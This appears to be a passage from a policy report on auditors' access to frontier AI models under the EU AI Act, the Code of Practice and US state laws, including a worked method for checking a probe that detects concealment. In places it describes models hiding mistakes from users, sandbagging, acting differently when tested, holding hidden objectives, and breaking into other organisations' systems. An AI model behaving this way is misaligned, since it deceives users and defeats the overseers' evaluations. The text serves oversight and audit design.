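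The second power, under *Article 92*, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information from Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand a face recognition model only after exhausting all other reasonable means. The AI Office has no such duty, and when it investigates a systemic risk, it does not have to find the documents insufficient first.

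The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may include:

- queries through a programming interface;
- source code and model weights (the network's parameters);
- the computers that host the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs.

The last item covers activations and steering, so the Commission could run the experiment that AISI cannot demand. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, and more. It can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's tests, so the provider can't learn the prompts and train a later model on them. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a provider might argue that a test of hacking ability doesn't require access to the weights. The Commission must give reasons for its request, but it doesn't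 have to prove that outcome tests would fail. By contrast, a New Jersey defendant who wants source code must show a particularized need for it.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. The Commission also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports further questions in November, some of them about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter urging the Commission to move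 on to evaluations and to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. They also dispute whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. If it does not, a developer could keep a model outside Article 92 by never releasing it.

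### The Code of Practice, state laws and voluntary access

Providers can comply with their duties under the Act by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part on systemic risk, sets out what signatories owe independent evaluators. They must give them adequate access, including, "as appropriate", the following:

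- activations;
- gradients, which show how a small change in an input or parameter would change the output;
- logits, the raw scores the model gives each possible next token;
- the model's written reasoning;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. The list omits copies of the weights, but an evaluator would rarely need them if the developer supplied everything listed.

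A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one it has already assessed. To show that the new model is at least as safe, the signatory compares benchmark scores and confirms that it knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. That test is weak where auditors most need internal evidence. A model with a hidden objective could have the same scores as its predecessor, and the signatory wouldn't know of any difference if nobody had looked for one.

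American state laws give outsiders access to documents. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It gives those evaluators no right to test anything. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, also covers safety plans and incident reports. A developer can write one framework for both Europe and California, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what it might look like.

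Under voluntary agreements, the developer decides what access evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators could often only query the model, sometimes with a view of its reasoning. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the 20 business days in the Code.

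| Route | Outputs | Documents | Weights or activations | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Existing test results | Yes | No | The Commission |
| Article 92 | Yes | Yes, with Article 91 | Both, if appropriate to the evaluation | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, including relevant training data | Activations, if appropriate | Evaluators the developer engages |
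| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | No | The public; the state, for incident reports |
| Voluntary agreements | Usually | Varies | Seldom | Whomever the developer chooses |

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Outcome tests can prove that a failure exists but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every possible input. An auditor with gradients can calculate which change to a prompt makes a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. An auditor who can alter activations can look for failures that no known prompt triggers. Further training on a few examples can bring back abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, training data and the results of internal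 tests, partly so that they can test what the developer did not.

One argument for interpretability uses the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. Outcome tests can only collect examples in which it did not. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to base the flattery on. The logic is sound, but a real model would rarely pass this test. A capable language model has to register what users say about themselves in order to answer them, so the information will nearly always be there. Even if one probe fails to find it, a better probe might succeed.

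Cen and Alur treat the ability to query the finished model as the minimum for any audit, because an auditor can firmly attribute the results to that model. Activations also come from the model, so this reason does not count against using them. The difficulty is that researchers can misinterpret them.

The two positions are compatible, because the minimum access for an audit may not be enough for every audit. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, but they think auditors can often do without access to the whole training pipeline. They would first decide which requirement to test and then ask what evidence could show whether it is met. Casper and colleagues would give auditors deeper access whenever the public wants closer scrutiny, and would have auditors always report what access they had.

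For face recognition, Cen and Alur's minimum level of access was nearly always enough to support a decision. For frontier models, Casper and colleagues make the better case, because these models may behave differently when they detect a test. But experiments since 2024 support some of their methods more than others. Further training exposed sandbagging, and steering helped measure the effect of evaluation awareness, whereas tools for reading activations did less well than carefully designed prompts. An auditor who has to bargain for access should therefore ask first for the means to intervene on the model.

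Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to three standards in the Code:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and minimal information | Minor updates; low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as activations or output probabilities, and substantial information | Large gains in capability | "The state of the art" |
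| AL3 | Full internals, including gradients and further training, and comprehensive information | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Common labels would help readers of an audit report see what the evaluators could have found, but the size of a capability gain is a poor guide to the access an audit needs. A minor update might enable a model to recognise tests, and an evaluator at AL1 could not use steering to test whether this had changed its behaviour. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe, instead requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is closer to what Cen and Alur recommend, but the developer and the evaluator still have to agree on what is sufficient.

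### Checking an internal claim

Access helps an auditor only if they can tell whether an explanation is true. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a probe on its model's activations detects when the model is about to hide a mistake from a user, and that the probe found almost no such cases in a month of use. An auditor could check these claims in six steps.

The developer first states its claim specifically enough that it could be proved false. It defines what counts as hiding a mistake, gives the probe's threshold and error rates, and names the exact model version, which it can identify with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the parameter file that changes if anyone alters the file. Without a fixed definition, the developer could dismiss any case the probe missed as one it was never meant to find.

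Next, the auditor confirms that users get the version that was audited. Anyone with access to the hosting computers can check which file they load, and the Commission can demand that access. An auditor without it can send the same prompts to the audited copy and to the public service. Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor has to compare rates. About 350 runs on each system would usually be enough to tell a refusal rate of 30% from one of 40%. The public service may also add instructions, filters or tools that change the model's behaviour, so the audited copy needs the same setup. Cen and Alur leave open how to guarantee that an audit reflects the deployed system, and buyers of face recognition have the same difficulty with NIST's results.

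The third step tests the probe on cases the developer has not seen. The auditor could give the model tasks in which a tool silently returns wrong results, then record whether the model noticed and whether it told the user. Because the auditor planted the errors, it knows the correct answer for part of the test. The auditor should also run an ordinary monitor that reads only the model's text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions contain a hidden mistake, and the text monitor finds 70 of them while the probe finds 75, with equally few false alarms. If both find the same 65, the probe adds only ten, and internal access is worth much less when the text already reveals most of the cases.

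A probe can predict hidden mistakes well without measuring concealment. It might instead respond to difficult tasks, where models make more mistakes and so have more to hide. The auditor can test this by suppressing the probe's direction in the activations and counting hidden mistakes again, then doing the same with random directions at the same strength for comparison. The developer should predict beforehand whether the count will rise or fall, because the effect of steering can be hard to guess, as it was with Anthropic's feature for risky code. If suppression doesn't change the count, the probe may still be useful as a detector, but the developer should not claim to have found the cause of the concealment, and no one should expect the probe to work on easy tasks.

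For the fifth step, someone other than the developer trains some copies of the model to hide mistakes (the faulty copies) and others on harmless material (the sound copies). The investigators apply the probe without knowing which are faulty. Testing the sound copies gives a false alarm rate, which AuditBench lacked. If the probe flags 45 of 50 faulty copies, its detection rate is 90%, though with so few copies the true rate could be from 78% to 97%. If it flags 5 of 100 sound copies, the false alarm rate is 5%, with a range of about 2% to 11%. The developer should not learn the planted faults in advance, or it could tune the probe to them.

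Finally, a second team repeats the work from the written claim, using its own tasks and, if possible, its own code, since shared code would carry over any errors. Repeating the work also makes it harder for the developer to publish only the best of many runs. The team needs the same model version, which may no longer be in service, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after its developer has replaced it.

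An auditor who cannot see activations can still take part in every step by choosing the cases and having the developer run the probe on them. The auditor then needs a way to confirm that the developer ran what it said it did.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Suppose a detector has passed these checks. It catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and 2% of all models are faulty. Among 1,000 models, 20 are faulty, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound models. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right:

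P(faulty, given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 27%

Most of the alarms are false because there are 49 times as many sound models as faulty ones. The same kind of imbalance made most police alerts false despite a low FPIR. Given the ranges from the trial of 150 copies, the 27% could be as low as 12% or as high as 55%.

An alarm of this kind is not enough by itself to keep a model off the market, because nearly three in four such alarms would flag a sound model. The Commission can block a model as an urgent interim measure, but it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and a 27% chance of a fault is not such evidence.

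The detector is much more useful for choosing which models to investigate further. Investigating only the 67 flagged models would find 18 of the 20 faulty ones. At 20 business days per model, one team would need a little over five years, compared with about 80 years for all 1,000. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 87% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so a better second test would look for the behaviour itself, in logs or in new tasks.

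A developer can't rely on a clean result to clear a model, because nobody knows whether the detector catches natural faults as often as planted ones. If it does, only two of the 933 models it does not flag are faulty, or 0.2%, down from 2% before the test. If it catches only 30% of natural faults, 14 faulty models pass, and the chance that an unflagged model is faulty is 1.5%, hardly lower than before the test.

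Nobody knows the starting rate either. A regulator usually has one model in front of it, so the 2% is a judgement about that model, perhaps informed by earlier ones. The result changes a great deal with that judgement:

| Chance of a fault before the test | After an alarm | After a clean result | After a clean result, if the detector catches only 30% of natural faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
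| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 42% |

Cen and Alur's account of the burden of proof helps decide who should bear this uncertainty. If the auditor presumes that a model complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible, whereas presuming that it does not comply gives the developer a reason to supply evidence. The second presumption is more suitable when a developer asks a regulator to clear a model on the strength of a probe, because the developer is best placed to show how often the probe misses real faults. It also keeps a small test from counting in the developer's favour, as it can under the National Physical Laboratory's criteria.

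### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues add that some calculations on activations could let an outsider reconstruct the weights, so withholding only the weight file may not protect them.

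Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers reduces the risk. Evaluators would send their experiments through an interface that can run probes, steering or further training but does not let anyone copy the model. In one version, they write the experiment on a mock model, and the developer runs it on the real one. But the developer then sees the test, and a dishonest one could alter the result. The Commission's right to switch off logging protects the test better, but the provider then has no record if an evaluator misuses the model.

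Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that can run a program without revealing it to the computer's owner, could in principle protect both sides. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools currently too inefficient for very large computations, and note that enclaves still need all parties online at once. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also examines ways to give evaluators secure access to internals.

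Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since it has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. They argue that, with suitable contracts and penalties, auditors need not be a greater risk than employees, whom rival developers regularly try to recruit. Trade secrets therefore justify controlling how auditors use a model's internals, but they are a weak reason to refuse all access.

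The Commission's outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and have security arrangements in place. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission also considers any contract the expert had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward, because the people with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them. A provider can object to the Commission's choice of expert.

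Staffing may be the tighter limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit, higher pay and faster hiring. Developers also need staff for audits, to build interfaces, supervise access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a single contact person would save both sides time.

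The checks also differ greatly in cost. Writing down a claim and testing it on new cases is fairly cheap, and many false claims would fail that test. Training 150 copies of a frontier model, with and without planted faults, could be very expensive, even if each needed only a little extra training. A regulator could reserve that trial for methods a developer wants to use to clear a model, make the developer pay for it, and have an independent team choose the faults.
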